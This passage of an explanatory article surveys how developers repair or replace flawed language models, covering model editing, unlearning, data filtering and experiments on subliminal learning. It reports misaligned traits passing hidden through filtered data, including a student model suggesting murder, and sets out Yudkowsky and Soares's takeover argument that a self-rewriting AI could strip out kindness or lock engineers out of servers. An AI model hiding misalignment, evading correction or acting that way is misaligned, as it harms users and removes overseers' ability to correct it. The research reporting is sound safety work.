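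Diagnosis is the weak point in the optimistic case. Boudry and Friederich describe engineers' understanding of AI systems as "far from perfect". A developer can often see that a model gives wrong answers without knowing which weights are responsible or why training produced them. A repair may then correct the wrong answers that the developer tested and leave others in place.

### What a delay costs: an invented example

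An example with invented figures shows how much speed and thoroughness each matter. Suppose people have 100 million conversations a month with a flawed model, 95 million through the company's servers and 5 million on downloaded copies.

If the company waits four months for a successor, people use the flawed hosted model for 4 × 95 = 380 units in the meantime. Customers then switch gradually, so use of the old model halves every month. If it declines smoothly, the remaining use is 95/ln 2, or about 137 units, which brings the total to about 517. The company could avoid the last 137 units by switching the old model off on the day the successor arrives, but its customers might object.

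If the company instead finishes a complete repair in three days, or a tenth of a month, flawed hosted use is only 9.5 units. A repair that removes 70% of the fault is harder to count, but one way is to treat each unit after the repair as 0.3 of a flawed unit. About 507.5 of the original 517 units fall after the third day, and 30% of those is about 152, so adding the first 9.5 gives about 162.

| What the company does for the first model | Flawed hosted use if the successor is sound | Flawed hosted use if the successor has the fault |
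|---|---:|---:|
| Waits for the successor | 517 | 897 |
| Removes 70% of the fault in three days | 162 | 542 |
| Repairs it completely in three days | 9.5 | 389.5 |

The last column assumes that the successor inherits the whole fault and nobody repairs it. A sound third model arrives four months after the successor, and customers switch to it at the same pace as before. Inheritance adds 380 units, or four months of hosted use, to every row. In the bottom row, the company repairs the first model almost at once and then moves its customers to a model with the same fault, so nearly all of the flawed use comes from the successor.

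The company could prevent most of this with a simple test of the successor for the old fault. If it runs the test and completes a repair three days after release, inheritance adds only about a third of a unit, because hardly anyone has switched by then. Testing before release could prevent that addition too.

In the example, a complete repair would have to arrive within about 51 days to beat the quick partial repair, which removes 70% of the fault. If the company makes both repairs, the partial one after three days and the complete one after a month, flawed hosted use before a sound successor arrives is about 35 units.

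If their owners change nothing, downloaded copies add 5 units a month in every case, which is small compared with 517. After a complete hosted repair, however, they exceed the entire hosted total in less than two months, and they add 60 units over a year. As a company gets better at repairing its own service, copies it can't reach account for a larger share of the remaining flawed use.

The totals assume that repairs don't introduce new faults. They also treat every unit alike, which is reasonable for clumsy prose but not for a fault that can do irreversible harm the first time it appears.

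### Faults that leave nobody to correct them

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are concerned with the most extreme faults of this kind. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Kraus (2025) reviewed in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, they argue that people can't learn by trial and error to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than humans. Correction over generations requires someone to survive the faulty generation. A lethal recessive allele becomes rarer because it kills some children while the rest of the population keeps reproducing. If a faulty AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to train a better one.

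In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky argues against relying on practice with weaker systems. He says safe experiments have to use AIs that couldn't kill everyone if they tried. An AI that could, he argues, would be in a different situation, and would know it if it reasoned well. He compares relying on such experiments to trusting someone with a billion dollars because they once looked after ten dollars.

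He also uses the history of spaceflight to show that careful testing can miss fatal problems. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked and built up during the eleven-month flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers understood the physics and had experience with earlier probes, but their tests on Earth hadn't reproduced those exact conditions.

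His example of the Viking 1 lander is more troubling for those who prefer repair to replacement, because it shows that a remote repair can make further repairs impossible. Engineers had designed the lander to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent one to improve how it managed its ageing battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive any updates, including one that would have undone the mistake.

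Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would correct itself in *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to the book. They argue that an AI that could rewrite itself would fix what it regarded as flaws. If it didn't already care about people, it would have no particular reason to consider that a flaw, and it might remove any kindness its developers had managed to instil. In Harris's model, this is a worry about what the programs design, which people don't control. People could refuse to run the result, but only if they recognised the problem and still controlled the computers.

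A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that the disagreement is about degree. Most of Yudkowsky's opponents accept that there will be a first time when failure could be fatal. They think experiments on earlier systems can teach people a good deal about it, and that those systems can do much of the safety work. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that people can learn from earlier systems, but he thinks they will learn far too little.

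His logic is hard to dispute for a fault that would kill everyone, because faster correction is no use if nobody is alive to make it. But the space probes can't settle whether a future AI will have such a fault. They show that difficult projects often fail the first time, but not how likely AI development is to fail or how deadly the failure would be. Developers can try again after most of the faults that users have met so far, such as wrong facts or an irritating tone.

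Lesser faults can also damage the means of correction. A company that has kept its old weights can usually undo a bad update, unless the faulty system has deleted those weights or locked the engineers out of the servers.

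## Experiments on repairing a trained model

If a company has no sound older weights to restore, it can try to repair its current ones. Researchers have tested such repairs mostly on open-weight models with about 8 billion weights or fewer, which they can download and alter cheaply. Their results may not hold for the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

### Finding the fault and changing the weights

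To repair a model's weights, a developer usually locates the part of the computation that produces an error, changes the weights there and tests the result. The tests should cover the original error, the same question in other words, and abilities the repair wasn't meant to change. For Heron, the invented model that confuses teaspoons with tablespoons, a developer might ask for the dose of a cough syrup, then how much of it to give a five-year-old at bedtime, and then for a soup recipe, where tablespoons are usually right.

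Most language models are stacks of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from other words, and the feed-forward part processes the information at each word. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a common theory that the feed-forward parts store facts rather like a lookup table. When the model reads "The president of the United States is", one set of weights turns the subject into a pattern of numbers called a key, k. The next set, the matrix W, turns the key into another pattern, the value Wk, which later layers use to produce a name. Researchers measure which parts of the model most influence the answer, and edit those.

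To change the name, they work out a value v that would produce the new answer. The existing value misses it by r = v − Wk. The simplest correction adds

Δ = r kᵀ / (kᵀk)

to W, because (W + Δ)k = Wk + r = v. But the same weights also handle other subjects. The value for a subject with key k′ moves by r × (kᵀk′)/(kᵀk), so a key that resembles k moves a lot. If that ratio is 1%, one edit barely matters. After 2,000 edits of the same size, however, the value could have moved by 20 times r if every edit pushed in the same direction, or by about 0.45 times r if the directions were random.

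Practical methods limit this damage by choosing the Δ that minimises

λ₁‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² + λ₂‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖².

K and V contain the keys and values of the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ contain those of old facts that the model should keep. The first term measures the edited model's error on the new facts, and the second measures its error on the old ones. The two λs set the weight of each error.

### What repeated edits did to early models

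Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced this kind of editing in 2022 with ROME, which changed one fact at a time. Their next method, MEMIT, could change thousands of facts in one batch. *HiEdit* (2026) describes both as methods for one-time edits. Because facts keep changing, other researchers tried applying them repeatedly.

In the experiments by Liu, Liu and colleagues on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, MEMIT failed within 2,000 successive edits, and so did AlphaEdit, a later method that takes earlier edits into account. New edits stopped working, and the model got much worse at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, a task unrelated to the edited facts. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of medical facts, reports that repeated MEMIT edits left Llama models writing nonsense such as random punctuation. In that study, AlphaEdit preserved most of the models' abilities,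 but the test stopped at 100 edits.

The Llama model still worked after 10,000 edits made in a single batch, so the number of edits was not the problem in itself. Liu, Liu and colleagues explain the difference by calculating a limit on how far the weights can drift. This limit grows in proportion to the number of edits if a method ignores earlier ones, logarithmically if it takes them into account, as AlphaEdit does, and not at all if it makes all the edits together. They therefore propose keeping a running record of the keys, so that each new edit produces the same weights as starting again from the original model and making every edit at once. In practice, rounding errors may still build up.

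Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* that general abilities depend heavily on a few dominant directions in the weight matrices, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. Their method, REVIVE, leaves those directions alone, and they tested it on up to 20,000 edits. *HiEdit* reports that rival methods declined sharply after 5,000 edits, while its own left most tested abilities close to those of the unedited model after 10,000. These results are encouraging, but each group tested its own method.

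### RESCUE: repairing mistakes in reasoning

A wrong fact is a fairly simple fault, because the developer knows exactly which answer to change. A model can also make the same mistake in many different questions. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to repair such mistakes in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one of their examples, a shopper buys a $100 string trimmer and a leaf blower that costs twice as much, gets 20% off both, and then buys ear muffs for $50. The model took $20 off each tool instead of 20%, and gave the total as $310 rather than $290.

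The team collected questions that a model got wrong and used another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to correct each answer with as few changes as possible. They then put a switch on every row of weights in the first model's feed-forward parts. They wanted to find a small set of rows that, when switched off, let the model answer the failed questions correctly without spoiling answers that were already right. They first used the corrected answers to guide the search, then refined it with reinforcement learning, scoring four new answers the model wrote to each question. Finally, they switched back on any rows that didn't need to be off for the repair to work. They call the rows that stayed off an error circuit. To make the repair last, they fine-tuned only those rows on the corrected answers.

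For each model, they built five sets of 100 questions, with one recurring mistake per set. They also reworded every question, keeping the names, numbers and method of solution, and switched off the same rows without repeating the search.

| Model | Type of error | Share of rows switched off | Correct, original wording | Correct, reworded |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen | Working back from a misleading premise | 0.32% | 2% → 93% | 28% → 42% |
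| Qwen | Tracking a changing state | 0.31% | 1% → 91% | 17% → 25% |
| Qwen | Averaging without the lowest value | 0.26% | 4% → 94% | 3% → 16% |
| Qwen | Adding up declining groups | 0.44% | 2% → 76% | 1% → 18% |
| Qwen | Working back from multiplied increases | 0.39% | 0% → 91% | 0% → 23% |
| Llama | Gap to a cumulative target | 0.62% | 1% → 95% | 25% → 60% |
| Llama | Converting scales | 0.74% | 36% → 92% | 35% → 53% |
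| Llama | Percentage risk | 0.60% | 6% → 95% | 26% → 92% |
| Llama | Unit price and total cost | 0.63% | 31% → 95% | 42% → 94% |
| Llama | Fees and change | 0.60% | 24% → 94% | 15% → 75% |

The location of the repair clearly matters. The same search procedure averaged between 0% and 13.5% accuracy when it started from random sets of rows of the same size, compared with 90% to 95% when it started from the circuits that RESCUE found.

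But the results also depended on how the questions were worded, especially for Qwen. With the rows switched off, Qwen averaged 89% on the original questions and only 25% on the reworded ones. Llama averaged 94% and 75%. When the team repeated the whole search on two of Qwen's reworded sets, accuracy reached 95% on both. A developer would have to know which wordings still fail, though, and users will think of many that the developer didn't.

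The team also repaired mixed collections of failures, first in school mathematics and then in medicine, by fine-tuning about 1.4% to 1.5% of the eligible rows. The headline scores come from the whole repair sets, apparently including the questions used to find and train the circuits. Separate public benchmarks test how far the repairs carried over to other questions. The last column below gives a hypothetical benchmark score, calculated as if each model had corrected the same share of its failures there as in the repair set and kept all its right answers.

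| Repair | Correct on the repair set | Correct on the public benchmark | Benchmark score if the repair carried over fully |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, mathematics | 0% → 53.5% | 80% → 91% | 91% |
| Llama, mathematics | 6% → 75.5% | 73% → 77% | 93% |
| Qwen, medicine | 3% → 78.5% | 59% → 60% | 91% |
| Llama, medicine | 0% → 81% | 59% → 59% | 92% |

Qwen's repair in mathematics seems real, since it removed more than half of the model's errors on the public benchmark. The medical repairs barely changed the benchmark scores, so a hospital that saw only the 81% figure would be badly misled. A likely reason for the small change is that medical questions depend on many separate facts, so learning the answer to one doesn't help much with the next.

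The damage to other abilities was modest. Averaged over eight other benchmarks, Qwen's score after the mathematics repair stayed at 66.6%, and Llama's fell from 62.4% to 61.3%. Llama's score on multi-step arithmetic, one of the eight, fell more, from 73% to 68%. Still, RESCUE did far better than LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. LoRA cut Llama's multi-step arithmetic score to 38%, and Llama's score on the mathematics benchmark the repair was meant to improve fell from 73% to 50%.

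Liu and colleagues then made five repairs in sequence, each building on the previous one. Average accuracy on the five error types rose from 1.8% to 90.8% for Qwen and from 19.6% to 92.6% for Llama, and accuracy on errors repaired earlier fell by no more than 8 percentage points. Qwen's average on the eight other benchmarks hardly changed. Llama's fell by 2 points, with a 6-point drop in multi-step arithmetic, and its score on a harder mathematics test also fell, from 48% to 42%. Five repairs are too few to tell whether such losses would keep growing, as they did after thousands of edits with the earlier methods.

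### Borrowing weights from another version

Sometimes a new version of a model gets worse at something an older one did well. In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tried a partial rollback by copying selected blocks of weights from one version into another, without any training.

One experiment used two versions of a small Microsoft model, Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini. The researchers looked for blocks with the same name and dimensions in both, ran both versions on mathematics problems, and measured how strongly each block responded. They then took the blocks that differed most and copied them from the better version into the worse one. With answers limited to 128 tokens (roughly words or pieces of words), the older model solved 30% of the problems and the newer one 16%. Copying 64 blocks raised the newer model's score to 26%.

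This recovery amounts to five more correct answers on a test of only 50 problems. Yoon and colleagues also tried several numbers of blocks and reported the best one for each answer length, which probably makes the method look better than it is. With 512 tokens, the newer model scored 40% and the older one 36%, so at least part of the "lost" ability may have been due to running out of space. The team tested only mathematics, so their results don't show whether the transplant harmed other abilities.

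In a second experiment, they copied blocks from a fine-tuned Gemma model into its base model. With 512 tokens, accuracy rose from 6% to 14%, still below the fine-tuned model's 30%. In both experiments, copying more blocks didn't always help.

A developer can also copy the change that fine-tuning made, rather than the weights themselves. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, subtracted the weights of a base model from those of its fine-tuned version and added the difference to another base model:

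new weights = target base + (fine-tuned source − source base).

Researchers transferred fine-tuning in both directions between Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1. Adding the older version's fine-tuning to the newer base model raised its score on a test of following instructions from 36.4% to 83.3%. Meta's own fine-tuned Llama 3.1 scored 80.5%. The older fine-tuning was much less useful for difficult mathematics, where the combined model scored 29.9% and Meta's scored 50.3%.

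Transferring fine-tuning in the reverse direction, from the newer version to the old one, is more interesting for people who can't leave an old model. With the newer version's fine-tuning, the old base model scored 44.7% on the same mathematics test, compared with 28.8% for the old model's own fine-tuned version. But it scored lower on a set of hard science questions, at 25.9% against 31.5%. A clinic with a heavily adapted old model might get some of the newer model's improvements this way without starting again, though it would need to test the result.

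The method fails when the versions are too far apart. Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints, copies of a model called OLMo 2 saved at different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuned each on the same mathematics examples. The last checkpoint solved 65.5% of school mathematics problems before fine-tuning. Applying the change from the checkpoint just before it raised the score to 77.1%, slightly better than fine-tuning the last checkpoint directly. Applying the change from the earliest checkpoint instead lowered the score to 19.6%. The researchers think transfer works best when a straight line between the two models' weights doesn't pass through much worse models.

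*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) presents another way to transfer fine-tuning to a newer version of a model without retraining or extra data, and warns that people who do this still need to check for biases and errors. Neither approach separates the improvements in a change from its faults, so a developer could transfer both.

### A repair that starts again from the base model

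Companies often say they have improved or fixed a deployed model when they have trained another one. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains the new model automatically. The system's developers work for Fastino Labs, a company that builds small language models for specific jobs.

The system uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to manage the repair process. It groups a deployed model's failures and discards those that training can't fix, such as failures caused by a bad prompt. It then writes new questions to check that each weakness is systematic. The training set combines corrected failures, similar-looking cases with different answers, and some of the model's earlier training examples to help preserve its existing abilities. The system accepts the retrained model only if the model scores well on the failures and gets no more than two previously correct test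 answers wrong. It also reruns the tests from the previous round to check that earlier failures haven't returned.

In every round, though, training starts again from the base model, and the system discards any fine-tuned weights from the deployed model. The new model shares a base with the faulty one but isn't built from it, so the "repair" is a replacement, even if customers see the same product with fewer mistakes. Atreja and colleagues chose this approach because it makes the cause of a failure easier to find. The behaviour they added depends only on the latest training set, so they can also undo a bad round by returning to an earlier set.

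The results were good on the company's own tests. In a task of recognising what customers wanted, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 99.3%. A second round reduced it to 98.5%, so the system went back to the first. In simulated deployments, the team fed models more and more misleading examples. Qwen3-8B's accuracy in mathematics rose from 75.9% to 81.2% under Pioneer Agent, but fell from 71.6% to 64.7% when the team simply retrained it on everything.

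Replacement was also quick, because the system reuses the base model and repeats only the fine-tuning. Training took 10 to 30 minutes for the models that write text and less for the smaller ones that classify it. A fault from pretraining therefore remains in the base model every time the system starts again.

### Why unlearning often hides knowledge

Some repairs remove something from a model, such as private information or dangerous knowledge. Researchers call this unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses the usual standard for success, which is that the model should behave like one retrained from scratch without the unwanted material. This is hard because training rarely stores a piece of knowledge in one place that a developer can cut out.

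Many methods instead train the model to make unwanted answers less likely, which doesn't require removing the knowledge behind them. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) identifies neurons that learn to suppress an answer while the knowledge remains, and *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also finds signs of suppression inside the models it studies. Testing only a model's behaviour may miss such a hidden fault, much as examining a healthy carrier may miss a recessive allele.

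*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) suggests that suppression may be a stage on the way to real removal. Its experiments moved a model's weights step by step along a straight line from the original to the unlearned version. The model first stopped repeating the unwanted text word for word but could still answer questions about the content. Its knowledge of the content declined only further along the line. A developer who tests only for exact repetition could therefore stop the unlearning too early.

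*Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that later fine-tuning on harmless data can restore content that a model had seemed to forget. A user of an open-weight model could therefore undo the repair by accident while adapting the model to their own work.

*Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (Luong and Chen, 2026) argues that unlearning is difficult partly because it lacks a clear target. If training keeps rewarding lower probabilities for the unwanted text, the result depends on when the developer stops, and training for too long overshoots. The paper's method, SHIFT, first moves a fine-tuned model part of the way back towards its weights before fine-tuning, then briefly retrains it on the material it should keep. The overall change in weights gives an estimate of the direction towards a properly retrained model. On a standard test, SHIFT came 3.7 times closer to such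 a model on average than the next-best method, and stayed close even when the researchers tried to restore the forgotten material.

This is a substantial improvement, and it shows that unlearning need not be shallow. But SHIFT requires the weights from before the model learned the unwanted material. Developers normally have these if the material came from fine-tuning. If it came from pretraining, going back far enough could mean repeating much of pretraining, which is the most expensive part of the work.

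### Leaving knowledge out from the start

Developers who are about to pretrain a new model can instead remove the unwanted material from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological threats. It reports that models trained on filtered data resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text, and that their general performance didn't suffer. Such a model has no hidden knowledge that a little fine-tuning could bring back, so someone would have to teach it the subject.

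Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering gives more lasting protection when developers remove material about a whole field of science or engineering than when they target narrow scientific topics or general tendencies, such as being rude or agreeing to harmful requests. A model can probably learn rudeness from so many sources that no filter will catch them all. Filtering is also difficult for knowledge with both good and bad uses. For example, people who defend computer networks need to understand how others attack them.

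Results on filtering out dangerous knowledge are also mixed. Casper and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wallace and others that found a version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The method may be sensitive to how developers carry it out. The cause of the failure is hard to identify because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering. The result is a good reason to test a filtered model as thoroughly as any other, rather than assume it lacks the knowledge its developers tried to leave out.

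One filter that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. The main limit of filtering is that, like natural selection, it can improve only later generations, so it doesn't help people using the current model.

### How external repair compares

An external repair, such as OpenAI's instruction to a model not to bring up goblins, is usually faster than any of these because it requires no training. For wrong facts, a company can keep corrections in a separate database and add one to the prompt when a question calls for it. Liu, Liu and colleagues include several such methods in their survey of model editing. These methods avoid the damage that repeated edits do to weights, but the system has to find the right correction each time.

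Training runs in *Pioneer Agent* took half an hour, so training time is only part of the difference between changing a model's weights and giving it a new instruction. After changing the weights, a developer has to check abilities that seem unrelated to the fault, because RESCUE and the early editing methods sometimes damaged them. A new instruction can have side effects too, but the developer can delete it and restore the old model exactly.

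Repairing a model's weights can reach more users than adding an external filter. Developers cannot recall weights they have already released, but anyone who downloads the new weights also gets the repair, even if it only suppresses the fault. The same users may not install a separate filter.

With an external repair, the company at least knows the fault is still in the model. After a weight repair, a good test score can make the fault seem gone when the model has only learned to suppress it on the test questions. If the company then fine-tunes those weights to make a successor, it needs to test for the fault again.

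## Experiments on how successors inherit traits

A successor can inherit an old model's faults without containing any of its weights. Developers often train new models on text that older ones wrote, and a model trained to imitate wrong answers will learn to give them. Researchers have also found that models trained this way can pick up habits from data with no visible connection to those habits, so checking the data for bad answers may not be enough to prevent this.

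### How distillation keeps old mistakes

In the simplest kind of distillation, the teacher answers a set of questions and the student trains on the answers. The student can also learn from the teacher's probabilities, if the developer has access to them. A teacher choosing a tag for a film might give "dark comedy" 70% and "violence" 30%, which is more informative than the winning tag alone. Training then reduces a measure of the gap between the teacher's probabilities, p, and the student's, s:

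Σ p(y) log [p(y)/s(y)],

where the sum covers every possible answer y. The measure is zero only if the student matches the teacher exactly.

This makes distillation good at preserving behaviour, including bad behaviour. Suppose Heron, the invented model that confuses spoons, writes "tablespoon" in 20% of the doses where "teaspoon" is right. A student that made the same mistake 20% of the time would get a perfect score, while one that never made it would get the worst possible score.

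Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Heirloom*, measured how many right and wrong answers survive a model upgrade in practice. They studied language models that run on a phone and learn its owner's habits, such as how the owner tags films. The phone stores these habits in an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the main model. When the manufacturer replaces the main model, the old adapter may not fit the new one. In two of the upgrades they tested, the new model had fewer layers, different types of layer and a 63% larger vocabulary.

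The Heirloom system runs the old personalised model on film descriptions stored on the phone and records the probability the model gives each tag. It then trains a new adapter to match those probabilities, so it doesn't need the tags the owner chose. The alternative is to keep the owner's tags and retrain on them.

Both methods roughly preserved accuracy. For 19 people's film tags, the distilled models scored between 0.3 points below and 1.9 points above the old ones, while a standard adapter with no personal training scored 12 to 15 points below. Retraining did slightly better than distillation on average, but it changed more of the old model's answers. The last two columns below are rough estimates based on the average accuracies and the share of right answers lost.

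| Upgrade and task | Right answers lost, distilled | Right answers lost, retrained | Mistakes corrected, distilled | Mistakes corrected, retrained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B, film tags | 14% | 21% | 21% | 30% |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B, film tags | 15% | 15% | 23% | 27% |
| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini, film tags | 13% | 17% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B, product ratings | 8% | 12% | 25% | 39% |

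Chen and colleagues think the difference comes from what each method trains on. A distilled model learns the old model's decisions, including the wrong ones, while a retrained model learns what the owner chose. The distilled models still corrected some mistakes, probably because imitation is never exact and the new main model has abilities of its own.

A control experiment confirmed that the personalised teacher mattered. With a teacher that lacked the owner's personal training, accuracy was 11 to 15 points below the old personalised model's. Copying the adapter's weights was a poor substitute for distillation. In an upgrade that kept the same architecture, the copied adapter loaded without trouble but lost 7 points of accuracy and gave wrong answers to 23% of the questions previously answered correctly.

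A company that mainly wants to avoid breaking things for its customers therefore has a reason to distil the old model, but removing a fault requires corrected answers. The company could do both by training the new model to imitate the old one on most questions and giving it corrected answers about medicine doses, though this only works for faults the company knows about.

### A preference passed on through numbers

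In April 2026, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger kind of inheritance in *Nature*. They told GPT-4.1 in a system prompt that it loved owls, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They filtered the results to remove any reference to owls, then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 on the remaining numbers and asked that copy about its favourite animal.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time. Students of a teacher with no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. They served as a control because fine-tuning on numbers could change a model's answers about animals even if the teacher had no preference to pass on.

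Cloud and colleagues called the effect subliminal learning. It also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers. In another experiment, the teacher was misaligned, meaning that it gave harmful answers. The student also gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Live Science took the title of its article, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, from one student's reply to a user who said she had had enough of her husband.

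The researchers warned that if a model becomes misaligned during development, "data generated by this model might transfer misalignment to later versions of the model". Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for Nature, told Live Science that he considered such accidents more likely than deliberate misuse at the largest AI companies.

### Why a shared starting point matters

The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose the two start with identical weights, and a little training moves the teacher's weights by δ. Take any unrelated question, and let J record how much the model's output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's answer to that question has then shifted by about Jδ. If the student takes one small step towards imitating that answer, its weights move by

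ηJᵀJδ,

where η sets the size of the step. Multiplying this movement by δ shows whether it goes the teacher's way:

δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖².

Because a square can't be negative, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, or stays where it is if the answer to the question hasn't shifted at all. If the teacher moved because a training step strengthened a love of owls, the student's step also strengthens it or leaves it unchanged, to first order (ignoring effects that become important only with larger steps).

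For example, in a model with two weights, training might move the teacher's weights by δ = (3, 1). If J = (1, −1) for some question, the teacher's answer shifts by 3 − 1 = 2, and the student's weights move by η(2, −2). The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the dot product of the student's change with δ is η(6 − 2) = 4η, which is positive.

This argument holds whatever the question is about, so numbers can work as well as text about owls. However, the proof requires the shared starting point. A student with different weights would have a different J, and the product could be negative. The student would also be learning every other difference between the two models at the same time.

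*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a demonstration by Cloud and colleagues using a network that reads handwritten digits. The network had some spare outputs with no assigned meaning. One copy, the teacher, learned to recognise digits using its main outputs. Another copy, the student, started from the same initial weights and learned to match the teacher's spare outputs on random noise. The student became much better than chance at reading digits, even though its training included no digits or labels.

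*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) both point out that the theorem describes only a single step near the shared starting point. Real distillation takes many steps, and the proof doesn't guarantee that later steps still move the student toward the teacher. The theorem also leaves open whether models with different starting weights can pass on traits.

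### Three open models, three results

Researchers can no longer repeat the main experiment exactly, because the GPT-4.1 fine-tuning service it used has closed. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) tried it on three models that anyone can download. Each teacher wrote 30,000 number sequences, of which the team kept 10,000 after filtering. They trained one group of students on these and a control group on sequences from a model with no added preference.

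The effect was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. The strongest result was for politicians, which the original study hadn't tested. Qwen's control students named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of their answers, while students of a teacher that preferred him named him in about 78%. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals.

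Replacing the numbers with chess moves weakened the effect, while shortening them from three digits to one strengthened it. The team had expected shorter numbers to leave less room for a hidden signal. Perhaps the signal becomes more concentrated when the teacher has fewer numbers to choose from.

Inspecting the data would not have helped much. A simple classifier scored 0.53 at separating a biased teacher's sequences from the control sequences, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The change in the students' general behaviour was a clearer warning sign. After training on numbers from teachers biased towards particular animals, Qwen gave a proper one-animal answer only about half the time, down from 99%.

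Subliminal learning seems to be real but unreliable. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports large differences among 30 traits in how well they pass from teacher to student.

### How numbers could pass on a love of owls

As a language model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can change the model's behaviour in a particular way. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the system prompt about loving an animal acts largely like a steering vector.

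On their account, the vector makes the teacher talk about owls and also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, in a way specific to that model. Filtering removes the talk about owls but not the changes to the numbers. The student learns to reproduce those changes by acquiring a similar vector, which also makes it favor owls.

Blank and colleagues tested this by intervening on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the system prompt, the student's preference almost disappeared. When they added the vector to the teacher without the prompt, the student acquired the preference. In trained students, undoing the change along the learned direction removed more than half of the trait.

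The account also predicts which traits will pass on. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs directly to Qwen didn't change its stated preferences, and students didn't learn those preferences from numbers either. Transfer between different models should usually fail, because a vector changes each model's number choices differently.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found evidence for the peculiarities but not for the rest of the account. They added random noise to a model's weights before using it as both teacher and student. If the number choices reflected real associations, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened the effect. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model.

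They then compared teachers given a steering vector with teachers given a system prompt. Students of the steered teachers learned a close copy of the vector, but students of the prompted teachers showed no sign of one, even though their preferences changed as much or more. The two teams mostly used different models and recorded the students' activations at different places in the text, so they may not have measured the same thing.

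The system prompt could affect whether a student shows an inherited trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the effect in Qwen to how the model processes its own name in the standard system prompt, which was present in both training and testing. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers with that prompt and 13% without it, compared with 9% for Qwen before any training.

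The same study found that the effect depends on how much of the student the training can change. With LoRA, a low-compute training method, a setting called the rank controls the number of added weights. For wolves, the effect rose from 21% at rank 8 to 50% at rank 32, then fell to 10% at rank 512. Nief and colleagues saw no effect when they trained all the weights, and neither did Blank and colleagues. By the summer of 2026, it was therefore reasonable to think that subliminal learning was an artifact of LoRA.

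### Transfer between unrelated models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, challenged that case, and with it the idea that teacher and student must be the same model. They used Pythia and OLMo, small research models that exist in many versions. Some share their initial random weights, some share the order of their training data, and some share neither. The researchers fine-tuned teachers to favour an animal, trained students on the teachers' numbers under many settings, and measured the probability of the animal's name as the next word.

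The table shows the share of students that ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, and by how much those students exceeded their matched controls. Chance alone would rarely have produced a share above 6%.

| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
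| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

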